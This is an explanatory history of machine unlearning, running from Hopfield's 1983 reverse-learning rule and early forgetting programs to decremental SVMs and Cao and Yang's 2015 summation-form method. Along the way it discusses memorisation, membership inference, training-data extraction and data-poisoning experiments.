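# A history of machine unlearning, from early forgetting systems to erasure rights and hazardous knowledge

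## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it. The term dates from 2015. Most of the early work had a legal motive. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in certain circumstances, and companies were already training models on such data. People now also want to remove copyrighted books, mislabelled training examples and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

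Deletion usually takes so little work that it is easy to overlook how hard it can be for a trained model. The numbers 2, 8, 10, 12 and 18 add up to 50, so their average is 10. If the owner of the 18 wants it back, anyone who kept the total can subtract 18 and divide the remaining 32 by four. The result is 8, exactly the average they would have had if the 18 had never been there. An average is a very small model of some data, and it can forget a number perfectly. The way neural networks are trained generally prevents them from doing the same.

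### Training, and why deleting the record is not enough

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A large network has billions of them. The training data are the examples (labelled photographs, hospital records, web pages) from which a training procedure sets those numbers. For a handful of examples at a time, the procedure computes the loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the right answers and small when they are close. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

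$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss on the current examples and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The important part is the $\theta_t$ inside the gradient: each step depends on where the earlier steps left the parameters.

A model with one parameter illustrates the problem. The parameter starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next number in the data. If the data is 8 followed by 12, the parameter moves to 4 and then to 8. Without the first number, it would have moved from 0 halfway to 12 and ended at 6. Subtracting the first number's step of +4 from the trained parameter gives 4 instead. This fails because the first step also changed the size of the second, which was +4 but would have been +6 if the parameter had still been at 0.

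When a model has one parameter and trains for two steps, the right correction can be worked out by hand. Pythia, a family of language models often used in research, was trained for 143,000 steps, according to *CheckMIABench* (2026). A record used at step 1,000 changed the starting point of each of the 142,000 later steps. The only known way to get the exact correction for a network like that is to run those later steps again.

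When a company deletes a customer's row from its database, the parameters of a model already trained on that row do not change, because they are stored in a separate file and training has finished. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a model keeps information from its training data even after the data are deleted from the database. The model has no corresponding row to delete, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that there is no clean way to find one training example among the parameters and remove it.

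### Memorisation, and two ways to detect it

This would matter less if every record dissolved into general patterns. Many do, but some don't, and memorisation is the name for a model's retention of particular training examples. A definition that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 makes it precise. Train many models with the example $x$ in the data and many without it, and compare how often each group gets its label $y$ right:

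$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f(x)=y \mid x \text{ in the data}] - \Pr[f(x)=y \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

An ordinary photograph of a cat has a memorisation score near zero, because a model trained on other cat photographs will recognise this one anyway. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite case, a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". Only a model trained on that picture would answer "chair", so the score is high. Unusual examples tend to be the memorised ones, which is a problem for privacy because people with unusual records are more likely to have them memorised.

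Few outsiders can train a model hundreds of times with and without a record, so researchers have developed tests that need only the finished model. One kind, membership inference, is used to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can do this using only a model's responses to inputs. Models often respond a little differently to examples from their training data than to new ones. To learn this difference, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data. The attacker knows which records were used to train the shadow models, and so can train another model to tell the two kinds of response apart, then apply it to the target model. Against models built from 10,000 retail-transaction records, the test reached a median accuracy of 94% for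 Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. It was right over 70% of the time on a Texas hospital data set. Membership can itself be sensitive information. If a model's training data come from patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was among them has learned the diagnosis.

A cruder version uses only the loss, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) gives it as a first illustration. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the example was in the training data.

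These tests are much weaker on language models. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 such models, with up to a billion parameters, to make one of the strongest known membership tests as effective as possible. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance. Under ordinary training conditions the score stayed below 0.7. Repeating training data raised it, from 0.620 to 0.744 when one small model saw half the data twice rather than all of it once. On Pythia, *CheckMIABench*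 found no existing test significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A membership test that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a language model has forgotten something, since the test would often have found nothing before the unlearning either.

The other kind of test tries to recover training data from the model. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes such an attack on face recognition. The attacker has a person's name and access to a system that returns a confidence score for that name. The attacker uses gradient steps, as in training, but adjusts the pixels of an image instead of the model's parameters, until the score stops rising. For one of three types of model, skilled viewers could then use the image to pick the right person out of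 a line-up nearly 95% of the time; results for the other two were worse. The attack produces a blurry likeness of the person, not an actual training photograph.

Language models can reproduce their training text exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and looked for passages that the model gave a suspiciously high probability compared with other measures, such as the probability under a second language model. Of 1,800 candidates, over 600 were verbatim training text. One gave a private individual's name, address and phone number, and Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) shows that a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" was enough to get such a result. The memorised passages were exceptions to GPT-2's average behaviour. Its average loss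 on training text was only about 10% lower than on text it had never seen, which had led many to assume that this kind of extraction couldn't happen.

Larger models can memorise almost entire books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it can reproduce nearly the entire text. The model has no other store to draw on, so the book must be in its parameters in some form.

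Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of test when they compared which examples were at risk, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a company must delete one customer's records. Those records are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The simplest way to remove the records' influence completely is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. Researchers compare every method that needs less computation against this retrained model, which corresponds to the 8 in the example of the average, because the forget set cannot have influenced it.

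Under this standard, a model may still be right about things in the forget set, because a retrained model may be too. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of shapes from which two circles and a star are deleted, leaving plenty of other circles but few other stars. The retrained model still recognises the two deleted circles, since it has learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. Good unlearning should do the same, removing only the extra knowledge that came from training on the deleted examples.

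Retraining on the same data can also produce a slightly different model each time, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A strict test of unlearning therefore has to compare the whole range of models it could produce with the range that retraining could produce.

Retraining a model after every deletion request would be slow and expensive. In 2022, Mercuri and colleagues estimated that training a modern deep model takes several weeks and may cost millions of dollars. Thousands of people might each ask for deletion, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and in principle each request requires a new training run. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, suggests that companies that already retrain regularly could collect a year's requests and honour them together, if the law allows the delay.

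The alternatives to full retraining come in two kinds. Exact unlearning produces a result with the same probability distribution as the retrained model, for less work, usually because the developer organised the training in advance so that each record affects only part of the model. Its advantage is that nobody has to measure whether it worked, because, as Liu puts it, "the algorithm is the proof". But a company that trained its model in the usual way cannot add the necessary structure afterwards. Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its parameters until the result resembles the retrained one. Methods vary greatly in how close the resemblance is and in whether anyone can prove a bound on the difference.

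### Removal and suppression

Both kinds aim to remove information from the model. Suppression only stops the model from revealing it. The simplest form of suppression is a filter that blocks certain outputs. Another is extra training that makes the model decline to answer certain questions.

Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removing information from a model nor suppressing it in outputs guarantees the other. Suppressed information may still be in the parameters, where another prompt could bring it out. A model retrained after a phone number's removal from the training data might still produce that number, because it has learned from the others what phone numbers look like.

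Someone who looks only at a model's outputs can easily mistake suppression for removal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 major unlearning methods on image classifiers by finding the internal features that correspond to the supposedly forgotten class and strengthening them while the model was running. With most of the methods, the model regained much of its lost ability to recognize that class.

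Judging forgetting by outputs also rewards the wrong behavior. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that a model retrained without the deleted material would often still give a partly correct answer about it. A model that flatly refuses to answer is therefore further from that standard, yet it scores better on many tests. They also describe the opposite error, removing too little, with the example of a model trained on someone else's worked mathematical solutions without permission. Blocking those problems would look like success, but the model might keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them.

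For this reason Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained model on a precisely specified forget set. In a paper from the same year, Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. In ordinary use "unlearning" still covers both, as well as plain suppression, so readers can infer very little from the word alone about what a method did.

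### Four questions

For any attempt at unlearning, it is useful to ask what the model should forget, who should benefit, what the resulting model should be compared with, and how anyone can tell whether it has forgotten.

Deciding what to forget is simple when the target is a customer's row in a table, but hard when it is a song. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, note that a songwriter who wants a language model to stop reproducing a lyric doesn't know which of its trillion or so pieces of training text contain it, quote it or nearly repeat it. When they built forget sets by searching for matching text, unlearning often suppressed the target only weakly. Forget sets chosen with the final test in mind worked almost completely, but made the model worse at handling other material.

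Liu distinguishes unlearning for people who want their data back from unlearning for developers who want to correct a faulty model. People may have a legal right to it and may want proof that it was done, but a developer can often settle for a model that behaves well enough.

The comparison with a retrained model is clear when there is a forget set and retraining is practical. When the target is a concept or a fact, it can be hard even to imagine the right result. Liu asks how a model should describe Joe Biden after unlearning that he is a politician.

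An observer may be unable to tell from the parameters alone whether data was deleted, even when the unlearning was exact, because different data sets can lead to the same model. With the five numbers, for example, removing the 10 instead of the 18 leaves four numbers that add up to 40. The average is still 10, so nobody who sees only the average can know whether the deletion took place.

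## Unlearning before privacy law: neural memories, problem solvers and support vector machines, 1983 to 2000

In 1983, researchers made a neural network unlearn things to improve its memory. A puzzle-solving program from 1988 and a method for training classifiers from 2000 also discarded what they had learned. None of this work was prompted by privacy concerns or requests to delete data.

### A memory that works better after unlearning

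Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, studied an associative memory, a network that can complete a memory from part of it. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of these states across all the neurons. Each pair of neurons, $i$ and $j$, has a connection of strength $T_{ij}$. To update, a neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the strength of its connection to that neuron and adds up the results. It switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below. Each neuron updates at random moments until none of them changes.

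To store a memory $\mu$, the network changes every connection by the product of the two neurons' states in that memory:

$$\Delta T_{ij} = \mu_i \mu_j$$

Suppose four neurons store the memory (+, +, −, −), and the network starts from (+, +, −, +), where the last neuron is wrong. That neuron receives −1 from each of the other three, for a total of −3, so it switches to −, which restores the memory.

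Two problems appear when several memories share the same connections. From random starting states, the network reaches some memories much more often than others, which the paper calls the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. The network also sometimes settles into patterns that nobody stored. The paper explains these spurious memories with an analogy. A network has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where grey resembles black and white equally. The two Walter memories share a name, but their colours cancel out, so the network may produce "Walter, grey", which it never learned.

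Their remedy was to start the network in a random state, let it settle, and then apply the learning rule in reverse, very weakly, to whatever state it had reached:

$$\Delta T_{ij} = -\varepsilon \, \mu_i \mu_j$$

They tried this on 32 neurons holding five memories, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Before unlearning, the network reached its most accessible memory about three times as often as its least accessible one. Afterward the ratio was 1.4, and fewer random starts ended in spurious memories.

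The authors explained the more even access with a quantity they called energy:

$$E = -\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij} \, \mu_i \mu_j$$

As the neurons update, the energy can only go down, so the network behaves like a ball rolling into a valley. Stored memories are at the bottoms of valleys, and deep valleys tend to be wide, so more random starts end up in them. With 32 neurons, storing a memory lowers its energy by 32 × 31 = 992, and one unlearning step raises it by a hundredth of that. The energy of an unrelated pattern doesn't change on average. The network most often settles into the memories with the widest valleys, so it unlearns those most, and the memories become more equally easy to reach. Hopfield and colleagues also tried limiting the connection strengths and adding a threshold, but neither worked as well. They thought this was because neither change used any information about which states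 the network was reaching. The energy argument doesn't explain why unlearning affects spurious memories so strongly, and they wrote that explaining this requires a detailed analysis.

They also warned that too much unlearning would destroy the real memories. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, show this in simulations with 200 neurons. A network that can recall all its memories at the start keeps them through the early unlearning steps, but loses every one if unlearning continues long enough.

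The 1983 learning rule is mathematically a gradient step that lowers the energy of a chosen state, and the unlearning rule is a smaller gradient step that raises it. Gradient ascent, which trains a language model to get worse at predicting chosen text, also reverses the sign of learning, but the similarity alone is not evidence that anyone took the idea from Hopfield.

The same rule could have deleted a chosen memory exactly. Each connection strength is a sum with one term per memory, so applying the reversed rule to a stored memory at full strength ($\varepsilon = 1$) leaves the connections as if the network had never stored it, just as subtracting the 18 removes it from the total of five numbers. The 1983 paper didn't use the rule this way. It let the random starts determine what the network forgot, and measured success by how well the network could recall everything else.

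### Dreaming in order to forget

In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison (1983) used the same idea in a theory of dreams, writing in *The function of dream sleep* that "we dream in order to forget." A network that stores too many patterns, or patterns that overlap too much, may make bizarre associations ("fantasy"), fall into the same few states whatever the input ("obsession"), or respond to signals that should have no effect ("hallucination"). They suggested that a brain could reduce these faults by shutting off its inputs and outputs, setting off random activity and weakening whatever connections produced the resulting patterns. They thought this happens in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

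The two groups had arrived at reverse learning independently. Crick and Mitchison heard about Hopfield's work after submitting their own paper, then repeated his simulations and confirmed the general conclusions. This was good evidence that reverse learning can work in a very simplified network, but not that sleeping brains use it. They said it remained to be seen how well it would work in more realistic networks.

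Physicists have continued to study the method, mainly to find out how many memories a network can hold. A standard Hopfield network can store about 0.14 memories per neuron, or 140 in a network of 1,000. Beyond that limit, it can't reliably recall any of them. In *Dreaming neural networks* (2018), Fachechi, Agliari and Barra combined unlearning with a process that strengthens the real memories. They reached one memory per neuron, the theoretical maximum for networks whose connections are equally strong in both directions. In *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026), Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima mathematically analyzed a variant that skips the random starts, and also concluded that unlearning increases capacity by suppressing spurious memories.

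Marinari and colleagues combined unlearning with a limit on connection strengths, one of the changes that had given disappointing results when tried alone in 1983. With this limit, an overloaded network keeps its newest memories and gradually loses the older ones, rather than losing everything. Without unlearning, their heavily overloaded network of 200 neurons could recall about 10 memories, and the right amount of unlearning roughly tripled that.

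### When correct knowledge gets in the way

Spurious memories are mistakes, so a network works better without them. In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, Markovitch and Scott (1988) found that a program could also improve by forgetting things that were true.

Their program, FUNES (presumably named after the Borges character who could forget nothing), searched for a path from one state to another, as a person does when solving a sliding-tile puzzle. It learned by saving useful sequences of moves, called macros, which it could then use as single moves. A macro can shorten a solution, but it also gives the program one more option to consider wherever it applies. If a puzzle allows three moves at every position and takes six moves to solve, there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences to try. Adding two macros that can be used anywhere raises the number of options to five. Even if they shorten the solution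 to five steps, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences to try.

Most of what FUNES learned had negative value, although it was correct and came from solving similar problems. Deleting macros according to how much searching they saved and how often the program used them made it much more efficient. When the researchers repeated the experiment, deleting macros at random worked just as well. *Information Filtering* (1993) explained that FUNES had learned so many overlapping macros that another was always available when it lost one, and each deletion left it with fewer options to search. The value of any one macro depended on which others the program had.

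They found an even earlier example of useful forgetting in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. It saved board positions, and when memory ran short it discarded the ones it had used least.

Deletion was much less successful in LASSY, a later program by Markovitch and Scott that answered questions about a laboratory's computer network. LASSY saved each intermediate result it proved to avoid proving it again. After training on 25 problems, it had 117 saved results and needed about twice as much work to solve 20 test problems as it had before training. Markovitch and Scott removed the results in batches of 12, starting with those that seemed least useful. Performance didn't return to its original level until almost all of them were gone.

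The trouble came from questions that had no answer, such as a request for a connection between two machines that weren't connected. LASSY would use a saved result as a shortcut, reach a dead end, go back, and search the same ground again by the longer route. On questions that did have an answer, the saved results helped. So the researchers kept all of them but stopped the program from using them when past experience suggested the search would probably fail. LASSY then did 2.5 times better than it had with no saved results.

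This was suppression rather than removal, and it was clearly the better choice here. The blocked results were still in storage, which didn't matter because the aim was a faster program, but it would matter to someone who wanted their data deleted.

Choosing which items a program should delete is also hard when their value depends on one another. Scott and Markovitch (1990) point out in *Knowledge Considered Harmful* that any procedure for minimising this kind of harm has to consider every possible subset of what the program knows. LASSY's 117 results have more than 10³⁵ subsets. A later approach was to learn less in the first place. Finkelstein and Markovitch's program, described in *A Selective Macro-Learning Algorithm and Its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, saved a macro only if it led to a better position from one where the search had got stuck. After practising on small puzzles,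 it could solve puzzles of any size efficiently.

### Removing one training example exactly

None of these researchers compared their results with a system that had never learned the deleted material. In 2000, *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, described a method that gave the same result as retraining without the deleted data. They called it decremental unlearning, 15 years before Cao and Yang gave machine unlearning its name.

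A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes of training points with a boundary, and tries to leave the widest possible gap between them. It classifies a new point $x$ by the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$$

where $y_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training point $x_j$, $K$ measures how similar two points are, and $b$ is a constant. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ determines how much influence a training point has. Training finds the best coefficients between zero and some maximum, $C$.

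In the optimal solution, every training point belongs to one of three groups. Points outside the gap and on the correct side have a coefficient of zero, so they have no influence on the boundary. Points on the edge of the gap can have any coefficient from zero to $C$. Points inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary have a coefficient of $C$. The coefficients must also have the same sum in both classes. Any solution that meets all these conditions is optimal.

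To remove a point, the method gradually lowers its coefficient to zero. At each stage it solves linear equations to find how $b$ and the coefficients of the points on the edge must change to keep the conditions true for every other point. If another point reaches the limit of its group, the method moves it to its new group, updates the equations and continues.

Three points on a line can illustrate this. One class has a point at 1, and the other has points at 3 and 7. The boundary is at 2, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. With $K$ as ordinary multiplication and a large enough $C$, the points at 1 and 3 both have a coefficient of 1/2, and the point at 7 has a coefficient of zero. Removing the point at 3 means gradually lowering its coefficient to zero. At first, the coefficient of the point at 1 falls equally, and the boundary moves to the right. When both coefficients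 reach 1/6, the boundary is at 4 and the gap has widened until the point at 7 is on its edge. The coefficient of the point at 7 then rises as that of the point at 3 falls to zero. Meanwhile, the boundary stays at 4, halfway between 1 and 7, which is exactly where training on those two points alone would have put it.

This works in general because a point with a coefficient of zero drops out of the formula. *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (Laskov, Gehl and colleagues, 2006) explains that the remaining points still meet the conditions, so the solution is optimal for the smaller data set. The problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and the order in which the points arrived doesn't matter. Neural networks trained by gradient steps have no such guarantee, since each step depends on the ones before it. Cauwenberghs and Poggio said their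 method could extend to other models with the same kind of convex training problem, which excludes deep networks.

The method also needs the rest of the training data. The point at 7 had no influence on the original boundary, so someone might have thrown it away to save space. Without it, the method could not have found the correct new boundary.

Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted to use unlearning to estimate how often a classifier would be wrong on new data. The standard leave-one-out procedure removes one training point, trains a classifier on the others and checks whether it gets the missing point right. The procedure repeats this for every point, so 1,000 points normally take 1,000 training runs. With decremental unlearning, each test starts from the classifier already trained on all the points and unlearns one of them. Testing every point this way takes roughly as much computation as training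 once with Cauwenberghs and Poggio's own step-by-step method.

In the example, the new boundary at 4 leaves the removed point at 3 on the wrong side, which counts as one error. The boundary passes 3 when the point's coefficient has fallen to 1/4, and lowering the coefficient further can't bring the point back to the correct side, so the procedure stops there and records the error. An actual deletion would have to continue until the coefficient reached zero.

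Few people took up the method at first. In 2006, Laskov and colleagues described its acceptance as "somewhat marginal" and knew of no successful practical application. They noted that the original software used unlearning only for the leave-one-out estimate. Their own version made training 5 to 20 times faster, and they suggested uses in drug discovery and in monitoring network traffic. They explained how to remove an example, but their analysis dealt mostly with adding new ones as they arrived.

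## The paper that named machine unlearning: Cao and Yang, 2015

Decremental learning needed a new method for each kind of model. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) proposed a single method that they expected to work for almost every kind, and called the process machine unlearning. Ten years later, the paper won a Test of Time Award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for introducing the concept, according to Columbia Computer Science's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards*.

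Unlearning was one part of Cao and Yang's larger plan. They used the term "lineage" for the whole network of data, computations and derived data. For example, a photo service stores each uploaded picture in several sizes and formats, and a backup system copies them all elsewhere. A film site uses its customers' ratings to compute how similar each pair of films is, then uses the similarities to predict what someone will think of a film they haven't seen.

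Cao and Yang wanted "forgetting systems" that would track the lineage of data. A user could ask such a system to forget something as small as one search. The system would delete the record, undo its effects on everything computed from it, and work with any other service the data had reached. They thought this might eventually work across the whole Web.

Existing tools solved only part of the problem. Secure deletion wipes a file from a disk but mostly leaves whatever other programs have computed from it. Software that tracks the flow of information can follow direct copies, but it usually stops at statistics and machine learning, because it would otherwise have to mark almost everything as derived from almost everything else. Cao and Yang worked on making trained models forget, which they considered one of the hardest parts of a forgetting system, but they didn't build a complete system.

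### Three reasons to forget

The first reason was privacy. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain links about them, and researchers were finding that models could reveal personal data. Cao and Yang cite an attack that used changes in recommendations on the book site LibraryThing to infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy.

Security was another reason to make models forget data. An attacker can poison a model by slipping misleading examples into its training data. In one attack that Cao and Yang describe, poisoning 1% of a spam filter's training emails was enough to make it flag a legitimate email as spam 90% of the time. Once the operators find the bad examples, they need to remove their influence quickly, because the filter stays vulnerable until they do.

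Their third reason was usability, and they gave an example from their own lab. One member lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member then kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

These aims don't all need the same kind of forgetting. Someone removing poisoned data mostly wants to restore the model's accuracy. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore left poisoning out of *Machine Unlearning*, saying that their privacy guarantee was far stricter than poisoning required.

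### Completeness and timeliness

Cao and Yang proposed two measures of a forgetting system. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining. Completeness is how thoroughly the system forgets, and they measured it as the percentage of test inputs for which the unlearned and retrained models give the same answer. Matching wrong answers also count, such as when both models mistake the same email for spam.

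When retraining could produce several different models, Cao and Yang considered unlearning complete if the result matched any one of them.

### Learning from sums

Their method comes from statistical query learning, a theoretical model developed by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. In this model, the learning algorithm supplies a function $g$, which turns a training example $x$ and its label $l$ into a number, and receives only the average of $g$ over all the training data, never an individual example.

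A computer can split a sum into parts and add them up separately. Chu, Kim and colleagues had used this to speed up training in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006). They rewrote ten common learning algorithms in "summation form", so that each processor could add up the terms for its share of the data and a final step could combine the totals. This changed how the computer did the arithmetic but not the result.

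Cao and Yang noticed that the same form makes deletion easy. Suppose an algorithm needs $m$ sums and decides on all of them before it starts. During training, the system saves each one:

$$G_k = \sum_i g_k(x_i, l_i)$$

To forget example $p$, it subtracts that example's term from each sum,

$$G_k' = G_k - g_k(x_p, l_p)$$

and computes the model again from the new sums. These are the same sums that retraining would have produced, so the model is the same too. This is how the owner of five numbers could take the 18 out of their average, with $m$ totals to correct instead of one. The work doesn't grow with the size of the training set, though the system does need to see the forgotten example once more in order to know what to subtract.

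Naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, needs only counts. Suppose 1,000 programs are available for training a malware detector, and 400 of them are malicious. Some feature $F$, such as an odd-looking loop, appears in 100 of the malicious programs and 20 of the harmless ones. For a new program with this feature, the classifier computes

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid \text{malicious}) \, P(\text{malicious})}{P(F)} = \frac{\frac{100}{400} \times \frac{400}{1000}}{\frac{120}{1000}} \approx 0.833$$

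If it uses more features, it multiplies in a similar term for each, as though the features were independent.

To forget one malicious program that has $F$, the system subtracts 1 from four counts. $P(F \mid \text{malicious})$ goes from 100/400 to 99/399, $P(\text{malicious})$ from 400/1000 to 399/999, and $P(F)$ from 120/1000 to 119/999. The answer falls to 99/119, or about 0.832, exactly as if the detector had trained on the other 999 programs. (The formula for $P(\text{malicious})$ in the 2015 paper has a misprint that leaves the denominator at 1,000.)

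The forgotten program may also have affected which features the detector uses. Many systems choose features with a chi-squared test, which scores how strongly a feature goes with one class. The score can be calculated from just the numbers of malicious and harmless programs with and without the feature. In the example, the score for $F$ drops from about 107 to 105. One of the systems that Cao and Yang tested kept any feature scoring above 10.83, so it would keep $F$. If a score falls below the threshold, unlearning removes the feature from the model.

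### When each sum depends on the last one

In many algorithms, some of the sums can't be specified in advance because they depend on earlier results. K-means, for example, sorts data points into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each average is a sum divided by a count, but the points included in that sum depend on where the centres were after the previous round.

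Training by gradient steps has the same difficulty. Ullah and Arora (2023) point out in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* that subtraction can correct only the first step, and the system must recompute every later one.

Cao and Yang's method leaves the earlier training steps alone. It subtracts the forgotten example from the sums behind the finished model, then continues training from there on the remaining data. The old solution should already be nearly right, so a few more rounds should be enough.

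If k-means sorts the numbers 0, 4, 10 and 12 into two groups, using any two of them as the starting centres, it ends up with 0 and 4 in one group and 10 and 12 in the other, with centres at 2 and 11. To forget the 12, the system subtracts it from the second group's total of 22 and lowers the count from two to one, which moves the centre to 10. Every remaining number is still in the group with the nearest centre, so training stops immediately.

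Retraining on 0, 4 and 10 gives the same groups if it starts from 0 and 10, or from 4 and 10. If it starts from 0 and 4, the 10 joins the 4, and the algorithm stops with 0 in a group of its own. Cao and Yang would call the unlearning complete, because retraining could have given the same result. But if all three starts are equally likely, a third of retraining runs end with this second grouping, which unlearning never produces. The 12 therefore still affects the outcome, even though it is gone from the sums. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, ruled this out by requiring unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining.

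The problem doesn't arise for support vector machines, which have only one best solution. For other algorithms, Cao and Yang acknowledged that their method might be incomplete. Training might never converge after the subtraction, or it might converge to a solution that retraining couldn't have reached. They expected both to be rare, since a practical algorithm has to converge reliably. That is a good reason to expect training to converge, but a weaker reason to expect a solution that retraining could have reached.

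### Four systems

Cao and Yang tried unlearning on four existing systems, changing less than 1% of the code in each. They attacked each system first, then checked whether unlearning the data involved would undo or prevent the damage.

| System | Purpose | Time to unlearn | Time to retrain | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Recommending films and books | 45 s | 4 min 56 s | 100% |
| Zozzle | Detecting malicious JavaScript | 0.987 s | 26 hours | 100% |
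| Spam filter | Detecting spam on social networks | 0.0215 s | 30 min | 99.4% |
| PJScan | Detecting malicious PDF files | 0.156 s | 0.157 s | 100% |

LensKit recommends items similar to ones that a user already likes. It computes the similarity of two films from the ratings that people have given to both, after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings than others. Nobody had put this calculation into summation form before, and doing so took some algebra. Forgetting one rating changes that user's average, so the system also has to correct the terms for the user's other ratings.

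In theory, unlearning's speed advantage over retraining grows with the number of users. But in the largest test, with 72,000 users and 10 million ratings, unlearning was only 6.6 times faster, because most people had rated few of the films and retraining could skip the missing ratings. In each of ten trials, Cao and Yang used unlearning to remove a randomly chosen rating, then compared the recommendations with those of a retrained system. The recommendations were always identical, and the similarity scores differed by less than a millionth because of rounding.

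The privacy attack on LensKit worked out which film a user had rated by comparing the film similarities from before and after the user added the rating. Once LensKit had forgotten the rating, the similarities no longer showed those changes. But someone who had saved the similarities while the rating was still included could compare them with the new ones, and the difference would point to the deleted rating. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) note in *Descent-to-Delete* that this is a general risk, because even when a deletion meets the usual standard, an attacker who sees the model both before and after may learn more about the person whose data was deleted than if the deletion had not happened.

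Zozzle was the most impressive case. Its code was not public, so Cao and Yang used an independent reimplementation, with 142,350 malicious samples from the Chinese technology company Huawei. To poison it, they added malicious programs containing five invented features that no harmless program had. The classifier then relied less on the real signs of malware and more on the invented ones, and its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. After unlearning, it had the same features and probabilities as before the attack, and its detection rate returned to 93.1%.

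Forgetting one program, as timed in the table, is about 95,000 times faster than retraining. An actual attack would involve many more programs. In this experiment, the poisoned programs made up a tenth of the training set, or more than 12,000. Forgetting them at about a second each would take over three hours, which is still much less than the 26 hours for retraining. Cao and Yang calculated that retraining becomes faster once the forget set is more than 63% of the training data.

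The spam filter was the exception to Cao and Yang's method. It used a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests to each post, and they had no summation form for it. They switched to another tree algorithm that can learn from new examples as they arrive, and gave it the poisoned posts a second time with the opposite labels. This adds counterexamples to the model without removing anything, so it is approximate unlearning at best, but it did repair the filter. Poisoning 1.75% of the training data had cut the detection rate from 99.1% to 17.6%, and the relabeled posts brought it back to 98.5%.

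The 99.4% in the table is the share of test posts on which the repaired filter agreed with the original one, which had never seen the poisoned posts. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two filters can agree often just by letting harmless posts pass. About 18% of the posts in the full data set were spam. If the test posts had the same mix, even the ruined filter, which let most of the spam through, would have agreed with the original on about 85% of them. A completeness score depends heavily on what is in the test set, as Cao and Yang recognised when they asked for a representative one.

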